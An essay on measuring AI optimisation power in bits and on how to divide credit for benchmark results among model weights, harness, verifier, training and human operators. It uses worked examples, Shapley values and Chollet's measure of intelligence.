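# Crediting optimisation to model weights, harness, training and human operators when AI systems are compared

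## The parts of an AI system and the measurement of optimisation

People usually compare AI systems by model name, as when a chart plots the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. But a score nearly always depends on the trained model, the software that runs it, the training that shaped it, and the people who operate it and check its output. The model's name doesn't show how much each contributed, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to buy a system, regulate one or judge how dangerous it is.

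Suppose a programmer asked a language model to repair a fault in a large program and forty minutes later had a patch that passed every test. Several parts of the system contributed to the patch, although the model would naturally be credited with fixing the bug. The model itself consists of its *weights*, numerical parameters that stay fixed during use. The weights only turn the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. A *harness* (some researchers say scaffold) chose which files to show the model, ran the commands that the model wrote, returned the error messages, discarded three failed attempts and started a fourth. The test suite served as the *verifier*, which distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. The programmer was the *operator*, who picked the task and described the fault clearly enough for the search to begin in the right place. A *training process*, meaning the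 data, the objective and the computation, had produced the weights months earlier.

The *composite system* consists of the weights, the harness, the tools and the person directing or checking the work. The same weights would have failed if the harness had stopped after one attempt, and one of the three discarded patches might have counted as a success if the tests had been less thorough. Saying how much each part contributed first requires a measure of the whole system's optimisation.

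### Optimisation power in bits

The best-known proposal for such a quantity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, treated an intelligent process as one that steers the world into a small target. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the preferences of the process. Find the outcome that it achieved, and work out what fraction of the possibilities rank at least as high. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

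$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

Here $x$ is the outcome achieved and $P_0$ is the probability in the absence of the optimiser. Someone who gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has hit a target of 2/8, which is 2 bits. A result that only one random try in a million would match or beat is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target. Taking the logarithm keeps very small fractions manageable and lets independent achievements be added. Hitting a target of 1/4 in one task and 1/8 in another gives 1/32 overall, which is 2 bits plus 3 bits, or 5 bits.

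Measuring optimisation requires a ranking of outcomes that is fixed beforehand and does not depend on the result. Any sequence of thirty fair coin flips has a probability of one in $2^{30}$, so anyone who could choose the target after seeing the flips could claim 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal to a process only if stating the goal and the process's power to achieve it shortens the total description of what the process goes on to do. The ranking is easy for the bug, since patches that pass rank above patches that fail.

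The formula also needs a measure over outcomes, some way of counting them. If every string of characters counts as a possible patch, working patches are vanishingly rare and the bits may run into the hundreds. If only the edits that a competent programmer might try count, the same patch may be worth three or four. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) deals with the counting by using a default distribution, which stands for one's beliefs about what would happen if one did nothing or took some default action. The optimisation power of an outcome is then the improbability, by default, of doing as well or better. An action $a$ with uncertain results gets the average over the outcomes it may lead to:

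$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,\mathrm{OP}(x)$$

The default distribution is the *baseline*, and most of the difficulty is in choosing it. If random edits would repair the program one time in a million, the patch represents 19.9 bits of optimisation against that baseline. If last year's model, in the same harness, would have repaired it one time in four, the patch represents 2 bits against last year's model. Both figures are correct, but the first covers everything that separates the result from blind chance, while the second covers only what the new weights add to the old ones.

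One comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a practical way to get a baseline. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room and is confident that without it the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy. If the robot tidies the room, that counts as 11 bits of optimisation. A reader who dislikes reasoning about imaginary worlds can instead run an experiment, recording what happens in the messy room with the robot and then in the same setup without it. Evaluators can do the same with AI systems by changing the weights and keeping the harness, or by changing the harness and keeping the weights.

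Another commenter on the same post replied that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and someone has to decide how much of that difference belongs to the baseline. A comment under a follow-up post, *Optimisation measures* (2023), quotes a later essay on meaning and agency that uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through streets he does not know. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive even though he cannot predict any of the turns. The essay suggests a baseline in which the friend turns at random at every junction, but its author finds this rather artificial. Nobody believes that the friend drives like that, so whoever builds the baseline must imagine a world without the friend's competence but otherwise unchanged, and it is not always clear how to do so.

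Measuring each part of a composite system by removing it can count the same optimisation twice. If the harness without the weights would repair the program by luck one time in a million, the weights get 19.9 bits of credit. If the weights without the harness, writing commands that nothing runs, would also succeed one time in a million, the harness gets 19.9 bits too. The total credit is then 39.8 bits, although the patch measures only 19.9 bits against blind chance. Dividing a joint result therefore requires a *credit rule*, a stated procedure for sharing it out.

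### Objections to the measure

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, whoever does the searching. If half of all solutions already have 99 per cent of the maximum value, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits add almost nothing. The reply seems right as a defence of the definition, but Armstrong's practical point still holds, because anyone worried about risk has to know what the outcomes are worth as well as how rare they are.

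Several other commenters complained that bits do not track difficulty in the ordinary sense. Under Armstrong's post, one compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem, in which a program must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. No known method solves every large case of satisfiability efficiently. But if the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each, a pocket calculator and a revolutionary algorithm get the same score. Under Yudkowsky's post, another commenter imagined two programs that each print ten million bits. The first must print bits that are all the same. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros or all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The second must print a pleasant song as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so the song counts as fewer bits, even though printing all zeros takes only a few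 lines of code.

Yudkowsky answered that the row of zeros looks easy only to someone who has already thought of the short program. A searcher making blind guesses, with a tester that reported only success or failure, would find the zeros harder than the song. He argued that impressiveness is a more complicated quantity, which depends on how humans divide up a problem, and that it should be built on top of the bare measure. He replied to a related comment with a deliberately absurd conclusion. If a problem with a short deterministic solution takes no optimisation, then checkers now takes none, because a recently written program plays it mechanically and provably correctly from the standard starting position. Some readers took this literally and objected. A later comment more sensibly described the solver as a maximally powerful optimiser for checkers, though perhaps not an efficient one, and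 said that its being deterministic was irrelevant.

The formula's main gap is that it ignores efficiency. It has no term for time, memory or the number of tries, and a critic in both discussions pointed out that exhaustive search gets the maximum score if given long enough. The same critic noted that the score depends on the size of the space searched, even where size makes no difference to the work. For example, finding a short program that reproduces the human genome is much the same problem whether the rules allow programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. A defender replied under Armstrong's post that resources count indirectly, since a system due for demolition in a year that spends the year on a hopeless enumeration achieves nothing and scores nothing. But the defender added that this works only for a score attached to a whole system, "agent+code+hardware+power available", and fails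 for an algorithm considered by itself. This concession matters here because it means that optimisation power as Yudkowsky defined it was a property of composite systems from the start, and a score for the weights alone requires further assumptions.

Another comment on Yudkowsky's post imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about more than Einstein can, but nobody would call him cleverer. A harness that holds credentials or a fast internet connection plays much the same role as the password. A further comment considers a machine that always solves a small puzzle with eight positions. It scores 3 bits each time, so its total grows for as long as someone keeps giving it the puzzle. The commenter proposed distinguishing the pressure a system exerts on a given occasion from its power, defined as the expected pressure per occasion.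 Readers need this distinction to interpret a report that a model solved a problem at least once in a hundred attempts.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for something better than a ranking. Coming second out of three is a real achievement if second is nearly as good as first, and a poor one if second is barely better than last, but the bits come out the same. The post therefore tries counting value. It asks what fraction of the expected utility by default, above that of the worst possible outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, reaching the 6 gives 13/28, or 1.1 bits. Unfortunately the answer depends on the worst outcome, including one that never happens. Add an impossible outcome worth −1,000 and the score moves to 2.0 bits, the figure that rank alone would have given. (The post describes the effect as driving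 the score arbitrarily low. The arithmetic of its definition runs the other way, but the complaint about sensitivity stands.)

The post also considers a method due to John Wentworth, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Raising expected utility is then equivalent to shortening the message needed to describe what happened, with each extra unit of utility equal to one bit. But units of utility are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so doubling the scale doubles the measured optimisation. Commenters proposed counting standard deviations of improvement over the baseline, or using a scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the best possible result. Both require conditions that many problems do not meet. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) calls the definition based on ranking alone "quite limiting", but no replacement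 in this literature has resolved the problem.

This last dispute does not affect most AI evaluations, because a verifier returns pass or fail, and ranking two outcomes loses only the information about how much a pass is worth. The choice of baseline still matters. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody will compute exact bits for most real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with. It has a similar use here, as a standard under which anyone who makes a claim about a part's credit must say what would have happened without that part.

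### Direct and amortised optimisation

The formula also doesn't specify when the optimisation happened. Yudkowsky noticed this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, when they wrote it, while the running machine had to work out every game afresh. Whether the optimisation behind a chess win happened during the game or years earlier depends on whether one counts the machine's work or the programmers'.

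Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gave the two cases names. *Direct optimisation* happens at run time. Faced with a new problem $s$, the system generates candidate answers, evaluates them and keeps the best:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(a, s)$$

where $U$ scores an answer $a$ to the problem $s$. Tree search in board games is the standard example. The program lays out possible moves, replies and replies to replies, and it builds this tree anew for each move. *Amortised optimisation* does the expensive work beforehand. Training takes a large collection of problems with good solutions, or with a signal that can stand in for them, and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ until it maps the problems to the solutions. A new problem then costs one evaluation, $f_\phi(s)$, and no search. Millidge borrowed the word from statistics, where it has its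 accountant's sense: a large cost spread over many later uses.

With unlimited computing time, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, whereas an amortised optimiser with unlimited computation for training converges on the best summary of its training data, which may not contain that answer. In Millidge's example of chess, a tree search needs the rules and a great deal of computation, while a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. In practice, designers combine the two approaches. The tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position was.

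A language model generating text in the ordinary way is amortised, because each pass through the weights evaluates a function that training has already fitted. Millidge adds in a footnote that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability", because the model can build on its own intermediate text. The footnote also notes that a person searching for the right prompt is applying their own optimisation from outside the model to steer it towards the output they want. Millidge allows that training might install a search procedure inside the weights, in which case an amortised system would contain a direct optimiser that nobody had designed. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary by another writer, treats direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum, which fits language models better than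 a strict division.

In the program repair, the weights supplied good guesses, which is amortised optimisation. The harness and the tests compared four of the guesses and kept one, which is direct optimisation. The operator's description of the fault narrowed the search before it began. A pass rate measures the combined result and does not show how much search happened at run time. If somebody copies the weights to another computer, the copy includes the amortised work, but the run-time search is lost unless the new owner builds another harness.

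### Generality

The bits of optimisation a system achieves on one task give no information about how well it will do on another. The checkers solver, for example, cannot be beaten at checkers but can do nothing else. Yudkowsky told a commenter that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and his short definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". A comparison of systems therefore needs a separate axis for *generality*, the range of tasks on which a system performs well without anyone rebuilding it for each.

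Yudkowsky's comparison of evolution with animal brains shows how much an optimisation process can differ from the optimisers it produces. Natural selection produced designs as varied as butterflies, cats and dinosaurs, but it takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both quickly and well, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. Until recently, on Yudkowsky's account, animal brains lacked both the generality of the process that made them and its ability to accumulate improvements, since what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains changed this, and a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

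In Millidge's terms, the beaver's skill is largely amortised. The search that found dam-building took place over many generations, and the beaver inherits the result. Someone who saw only the dam might give the beaver's brain all the credit and overestimate what else it can build. People can make a similar mistake with AI. If an engineer rewrites the harness for every new benchmark, the composite systems may together cover a wide range of tasks, but part of that range is due to the engineer. The clause "without anyone rebuilding it" is therefore important to the definition, but a table of scores seldom shows whether it holds.

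### What a comparison plot shows

Charts of AI systems' capabilities often use two dimensions of this sort. The best-known example is the "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definitions. *Performance* is depth, or how a system compares with humans on a given task, and *generality* is breadth, "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The grid has six rows, from no AI at level 0 to superhuman at level 5, and two columns, narrow and general.

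*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the thresholds. A competent system (level 2) performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system at the 90th and a virtuoso system at the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. A general system has to meet the threshold across most tasks. AlphaGo sits in the grid as a virtuoso narrow AI, while the general systems of about 2024 reached only level 1, "Emerging AGI". Those placements are now old, and they were always rough. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, notes that the positions of its example systems are approximate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the two-column scheme for treating generality as a yes-or-no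 matter, and that they proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

A point on this grid thus shows how well a system performs compared with people and over how wide a range. By design, it omits how the system achieves that performance. *Defining AI Agents* describes an approach to AGI in which only capabilities and task performance matter, whatever the process behind them. The grid also omits human involvement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the framework grades autonomy separately, as a dimension of how people and systems interact, and that a system's autonomy does not affect its place in the grid. Two systems can therefore share a cell even if one works alone and an expert corrects the other every ten minutes.

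The name "AlphaGo" referred to a whole program, trained networks and search together, so it matched what was measured fairly well. Evaluators of language models also test more than the weights, since they need some software to present the questions and collect the answers, and most now use a good deal more than that. Yet they usually report results under the model's name, which readers will naturally take to mean a set of weights. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent against the abilities of a well-educated adult, charts its results under "GPT-4" and "GPT-5".

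*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), recommends evaluating the whole AI system, including its built-in tools. The researchers observe that modern systems come with system instructions and tools, act on their surroundings and may call on other AI systems. They argue that isolating the core model will become less and less practical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside and the components may not be easy to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to what the deployed product will do. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

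Their recommendation seems right for someone deciding whether to deploy a product, since they will be running the whole product. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what a set of weights could do if other people used it, or whether this year's gain came from better training or better software. Those questions are about parts of the system, but each point on the chart represents the whole system. The same weights can therefore appear under one name at two different places on the chart if they are run in harnesses of different quality.

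## Rules for dividing credit between parts

Dividing credit for a joint result requires measuring the system with some parts missing. Let $N$ be the full set of parts, and let $v(S)$ be the system's performance when only the parts in $S$ are present and a baseline substitute replaces each of the others. A credit rule uses these values to assign a number to each part. Five rules cover most of the claims people make about AI systems. The rules address different questions, so they can divide credit differently even when applied to the same measurements.

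Take a task whose answers either pass or fail. A random generator produces a passing answer with probability $2^{-30}$ per try, about one in a billion. A set of weights does so with probability $2^{-10}$, or one in 1,024. The harness draws 1,024 independent samples and contains a perfect verifier, which returns a passing sample whenever there is one. (Real sampling systems rarely have either luxury.) The full system fails only if every sample fails:

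$$v(\{\text{weights},\text{harness}\}) = 1-(1-2^{-10})^{1024} \approx 0.632$$

Without the harness, the system submits a single sample. Without the weights, the random generator supplies the samples.

| Parts present | Success rate | Bits above the random generator |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0000001% | 0 |
| Harness only | 0.0001% | 10 |
| Weights only | 0.1% | 20 |
| Both | 63.2% | 29.3 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the random generator's success rate, so each additional bit means the chance of success doubles.

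### Adding a part or removing it

The *addition rule* credits each part with its gain over the baseline when used alone, $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. This is how much the part would help someone who has nothing else. In bits, the weights get 20 and the harness 10, a total slightly above what the system achieved. In success rate, the weights get a tenth of a percentage point and the harness almost nothing, so nearly all of the 63 points are left uncredited.

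The *removal rule* credits a part with what the full system would lose without it, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. This figure is useful when a part might fail or a supplier might withdraw it. Under this rule, the weights get 19.3 bits and the harness 9.3. In success rate, the weights get 63.2 points and the harness 63.1, so the rule counts almost the whole result twice, as it did with the program repair. The rule gives redundant parts too little credit. If the harness had a second perfect verifier, removing either one would not change the result, so both would get zero.

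Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, define a component's contribution as the change in performance when it is removed or replaced with a neutral substitute, but their experiment adds parts in a fixed order. They built a harness for a noisy version of the game Battleship in four layers: tracking beliefs about where the ships are, planning shots and questions, a rule-based procedure for revising the plan when confidence drops, and a language model that may write the revision instead. Over 54 games, the belief layer alone won 50.0 per cent. Adding planning raised this to 74.1 per cent without any calls to a language model. Adding the rule-based revision lowered it to 55.6 per cent, and adding the language model brought it to 53.7 per cent.

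The 24.1 points for planning are therefore its credit when it is added second, after belief tracking, not what the full system would lose without it. Jung and Son call the 95 per cent intervals for the two win rates non-overlapping, but by their own figures one ends at 62.9 and the other begins at 61.1. The improvement is probably still real. The credit also depends on the metric. On F1, a score that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship cells found, planning added only 0.017, and the rule-based revision that badly hurt the win rate added 0.012. Jung and Son had named the win rate as their primary measure before presenting the results, which at least prevents anyone from picking the metric that favours a preferred part.

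One study concludes that the language model's role was residual. The model was small, came last and ran on 4.3 per cent of turns, so I read the conclusion as applying to that order and that model. In the same study, GPT-5-mini chose every move without any of the layers and won 77.8 per cent of its games.

Removing a part to measure its contribution also assumes that the parts can be separated. Jung and Son point out that in many harnesses, a language model updates its beliefs, proposes an action, criticises it and revises it in a single call. Deleting the instruction to criticise changes what the model generates for the other steps, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to criticism alone. To avoid this, they made each layer a separate piece of software with its own inputs and outputs.

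### The Shapley value

A part's credit depends on whether it comes first or last, and Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed in 1951 to average over every order. Imagine assembling the system one part at a time in a random order, and credit each part with the change in performance when it joins. The average is the part's *Shapley value*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

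Here $n$ is the number of parts, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. With two parts there are two orders, so the weights get the average of 20 and 19.3 bits, or 19.7, and the harness gets the average of 10 and 9.3, or 9.7. The credits add up to the 29.3 bits that the system achieved. Measured by success rate, the weights get 31.7 points and the harness gets 31.6.

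This rule is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions together. *Efficiency* means that the credits sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. *Symmetry* means that two parts get equal credit if they make the same difference to every combination. The *null player* condition gives zero credit to a part that never makes any difference. *Additivity* means that if an evaluator adds the scores on two benchmarks, a part's credit for the total must be the sum of its credits on each.

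The even split of the 63 points comes from the way the rule treats *interaction*, the portion of a result that appears only when parts are combined. For two parts it is

$$v(\{\text{weights},\text{harness}\}) - v(\{\text{weights}\}) - v(\{\text{harness}\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

which comes to 63.1 of the 63.2 points. The Shapley value gives each part its addition credit plus half of the interaction. With more parts, it divides the interaction belonging to each combination equally among the members.

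Dividing the joint gain equally is a choice, and one could instead divide it in proportion to what each part achieves alone. The weights alone gain about a thousand times as much as the harness alone, so they would get nearly all of the 63.2 points and the harness would get 0.06. Proportional division also sums to the total, treats similar parts alike and gives nothing to a part that never helps. Additivity is the only condition that excludes it, and probably few people who argue about a model's share of a benchmark score feel strongly about that condition.

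*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for five components added to a model with eight billion parameters. Five components make $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and the experiment covered all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the credits as fractions of questions answered correctly were:

| Component | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.194 |
| Reflection | +0.065 |
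| Reasoning | +0.023 |
| Memory | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.057 |

The five Shapley values sum to 0.240, the accuracy of the full system, so the model with none of the five components must have scored about zero. The combination of tool use, reasoning and reflection reached 0.430. Removing only planning from the full set raised accuracy from 0.240 to 0.420, so the removal rule attributes a loss of 18 points to planning, while the Shapley value attributes a loss of fewer than 6. Planning evidently did less harm in smaller combinations. Each accuracy comes from 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. On HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents, planning again had a negative Shapley value, with a 95 per cent interval that just excludes zero.

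On HotpotQA, tool use accounted for 70 per cent of the credit divided among the five additions, counting negative credits by their absolute value. This is not a share of the whole system's performance, because the weights were present in every combination and so received no credit.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests whether Shapley credit tracks the quality of a part by comparing the credit for planning, reasoning and action modules across models with ratings by another language model. On algebra problems, the correlations were 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. The agreement is decent, but the ratings are one model's opinion.

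Averaging over orders also gives weight to situations that nobody will face. Half the weight in the harness's Shapley credit goes to the order in which somebody runs it on a random generator. A developer deciding whether to publish weights, when good harnesses are already free, needs to know how much the weights add to a harness. They add 63.2 points, and averaging that figure with a tenth of a point makes it less useful. The Shapley value is suited to fair division, as when several teams share a prize or a budget, but most decisions about AI systems concern a particular change to a particular system.

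### Bits or percentage points

In the worked example, changing the rule moves the weights' credit by less than one bit, but it moves the same credit by 63 points of success rate. The reason is that sampling multiplies the chance of success. While success is rare, $k$ samples that each pass with probability $p$ succeed together about $kp$ of the time, and logarithms turn this product into a sum:

$$\log_2 \frac{kp}{2^{-30}} = \log_2 k + \log_2 \frac{p}{2^{-30}} = 10 + 20$$

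The two parts hardly interact on this scale. The 0.7 bits are missing because the full system produces one passing sample per run on average, but some runs produce several, although one is enough, and others produce none. The loss grows as success approaches certainty. With 10,240 samples, the harness would get 13.3 bits if added first and 10 if added second, while the weights would get 20 if added first and 16.7 if added second.

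These bits differ from the averaged optimisation power in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, though both use the same unit. Against the random generator, a pass is worth 30 bits and a failure 0, so the average is the success rate multiplied by 30. That gives 19.0 bits for the full system (0.632 × 30) and 0.03 bits for the weights alone. Because the average is proportional to the success rate, it splits the credit about equally, as percentage points do. Anyone who reports credit in bits needs to say whether they took the logarithm of the average or the average of the logarithms.

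I think bits are better for measuring how much searching each part saves, and success rates are better for someone who needs the task done. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is about 10 bits, but the system will almost always fail for a user either way. Bits are also hard to estimate when a combination never passes during testing, because the logarithm of its measured success rate is minus infinity. A hundred failures in a row would be unsurprising at a true rate of either $2^{-10}$ or $2^{-30}$, which are 20 bits apart.

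### Replacing a part or crediting the whole system

The *replacement rule* holds everything else fixed and compares two versions of one part. It answers the question that a buyer or developer usually has, which is whether the new version is better than the old one in the system they run. Nobody has to imagine a system without weights. The result, however, belongs to the harness used in the comparison as well as to the weights. Suppose last year's weights passed with probability $2^{-13}$ per sample, so that the new ones are three bits better:

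| Samples drawn | Last year's weights | New weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| 1,024 | 11.8% | 63.2% | 51 points |
| 65,536 | 99.97% | almost 100% | 0.03 points |

The same improvement in the weights has no visible effect with one sample, a very large effect with a thousand and no visible effect with sixty-five thousand. An evaluator who tested only with a thousand samples would report a breakthrough. Experiments that test several models in each of several harnesses can measure how much the effect of the weights depends on the harness, and some express this as shares of the variance in scores.

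Replacing a part may also change the resources the system uses. The harness in the example generates 1,024 times as much text as a single attempt, so a reader might reasonably ask what better weights could do with the same resources. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that an evaluation of a component state what the added support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes. If the evaluation leaves out resources, readers can mistake the effect of using more of them for a better design.

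The *whole-system rule*, which matches the recommendation of Burnell and colleagues, credits the full 63.2 points, or 29.3 bits, to the composite system and gives the parts no separate figures. This avoids inventing a share for an interaction that belongs to no single part, but it gives no basis for predicting what happens when somebody moves the weights to another harness.

### The verifier as a third part

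The example has so far treated the harness as one part, but we can split it into a sampler, which draws the 1,024 candidates, and a verifier, which recognises a passing one. Neither improves the chance of success without the other. Without the verifier, the system has to pick a candidate at random, which is no more likely to succeed than drawing one sample. Without the sampler, the verifier can reject the only candidate, but there is no other candidate to select.

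| Rule | Weights | Sampler | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, in bits | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal, in bits | 19.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Shapley, in bits | 19.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Shapley, in percentage points | 21.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The addition rule now gives each half of the harness little or no credit, and the removal rule gives each half credit for the harness's entire contribution. The Shapley result in percentage points is more awkward, because the weights' share has fallen from 31.7 points to 21.1 only because the same system is listed as three parts instead of two. The weights' share in bits barely changes. Dividing the software into more indispensable pieces would reduce the share in percentage points further.

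The verifier may not belong to the harness. If the operator supplies a test suite with the task, every system under comparison has it, so it is reasonable to include it in the baseline. The sampler then gets all 9.7 bits of Shapley credit, twice what it got when the verifier was counted as a separate part, and the person who wrote the tests gets none.

### Chollet's discount for priors and training data

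The five rules measure what the weights contribute now. They don't distinguish between weights that have learned a general method and weights that have memorised the answer, and in the example both could be credited with the same 20 bits. François Chollet (2019) proposed a way to tell them apart in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge (*priors*) or supplying training data (*experience*), without improving the system's ability to handle anything new. A lookup table that returns the response for the most similar past situation will master any video game if its developer can generate unlimited examples. If an engineer solves an intelligence-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence is the engineer's.

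Chollet therefore divides by what went in. His definitions use algorithmic complexity: $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s \mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when given $t$. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill at the task, and $IS_0$ the system before training. Priors are the fraction of the solution that the initial system already accounts for:

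$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Experience adds up, over the training steps $t$, the relevant information that was new to the system at each step:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \bigl[H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t)\bigr]$$

Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the fraction of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training, $TrainSol$:

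$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

(Chollet's wording describes this as the fraction that the training solution explains. His formula and the discussion around it make it the fraction left unexplained.) The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where $\theta_T$ is the required skill at task $T$, $\omega_T$ is the value placed on achieving it, and $C$ ranges over the courses of training that lead the system to that skill.

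Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 100 relevant bits and receives 300 in training, so its $P+E$ is 0.4. Another starts with 600 and receives 200, so its $P+E$ is 0.8. If they reach the same skill and generalisation difficulty ($GD$) is equal, the first scores twice as high. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because a system that starts with much of the solution has less left to generalise to, so its priors can lower its score both by raising $P+E$ and by lowering $GD$.

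In Chollet's scheme, a training algorithm for a neural network is an intelligent system, while the frozen network it produces is a "skill program", an output that has skill but no intelligence. In the sampling example, the weights would keep their 20 bits of skill, and any credit for intelligence would go to the training process, after the discount. An analyst could instead treat a language model that learns from its prompt as the intelligent system and count everything in its weights as priors. The definition permits either choice, so the analyst still has to decide which part counts as the intelligent system.

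Taken literally, the formula has the strange result that a verifier built into the system counts as almost complete prior knowledge of the answer, because algorithmic complexity ignores running time. Given a perfect verifier, a very short program can find the solution by trying every string in order, even if it needs longer than the age of the universe. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add to the definition, but the main formula leaves them out.

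Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a given output. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends the simpler approach of choosing tasks that all the systems can learn, setting a level of skill they can all reach, comparing only systems with similar priors, and seeing which needs the least experience. This resembles the replacement rule because it holds skill and priors fixed and measures experience. He doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, raises a doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

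### The objection from evolved priors

If developers' priors and training data require a discount, evolution's contribution to human brains would seem to require one too. A child who solves a puzzle at first sight with little practice may still be benefiting from their ancestors' long experience. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this with François Chollet in a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. They were discussing ARC, Chollet's collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of small coloured grids, and on which language models did poorly at the time. Patel observed that our ancestors had billions of years of evolution to learn about physical and spatial properties, whereas models were only starting to train on images.

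Chollet's reply mostly addressed a different point. He said that models could read the grids well enough and failed because each puzzle was unfamiliar. He later said he would like to see a model solve ARC after training only on core knowledge, and Patel objected that children also start with what is in their genes. Chollet then required only that the training not explicitly try to anticipate the test. This condition is easier to defend but weaker, because it excludes preparation for the test and allows other priors.

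In his 2019 paper, Chollet separates three kinds of innate prior. He sets aside reflexes and other low-level control of the body as irrelevant. He would control for innate knowledge of the world by matching it between humans and machines. The test should assume only what humans are born with, which he takes to be basic notions of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry, and the machine should have the same knowledge. He would not control for innate ways of learning, because they "*are* intelligence", which is what the test is supposed to measure.

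Chollet adds that evolution can't have given people much specific knowledge, because it transfers information into genes very slowly, and only about features of the environment that affect survival and stay stable for long periods. Most core knowledge is therefore ancient and shared with other primates. He also treats evolution much as he treats a developer, noting that people today cope with situations that no earlier human faced. *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him defining intelligence by situations for which neither evolutionary history nor past experience has prepared us. So he applies the discount to humans too, but expects it to be small.

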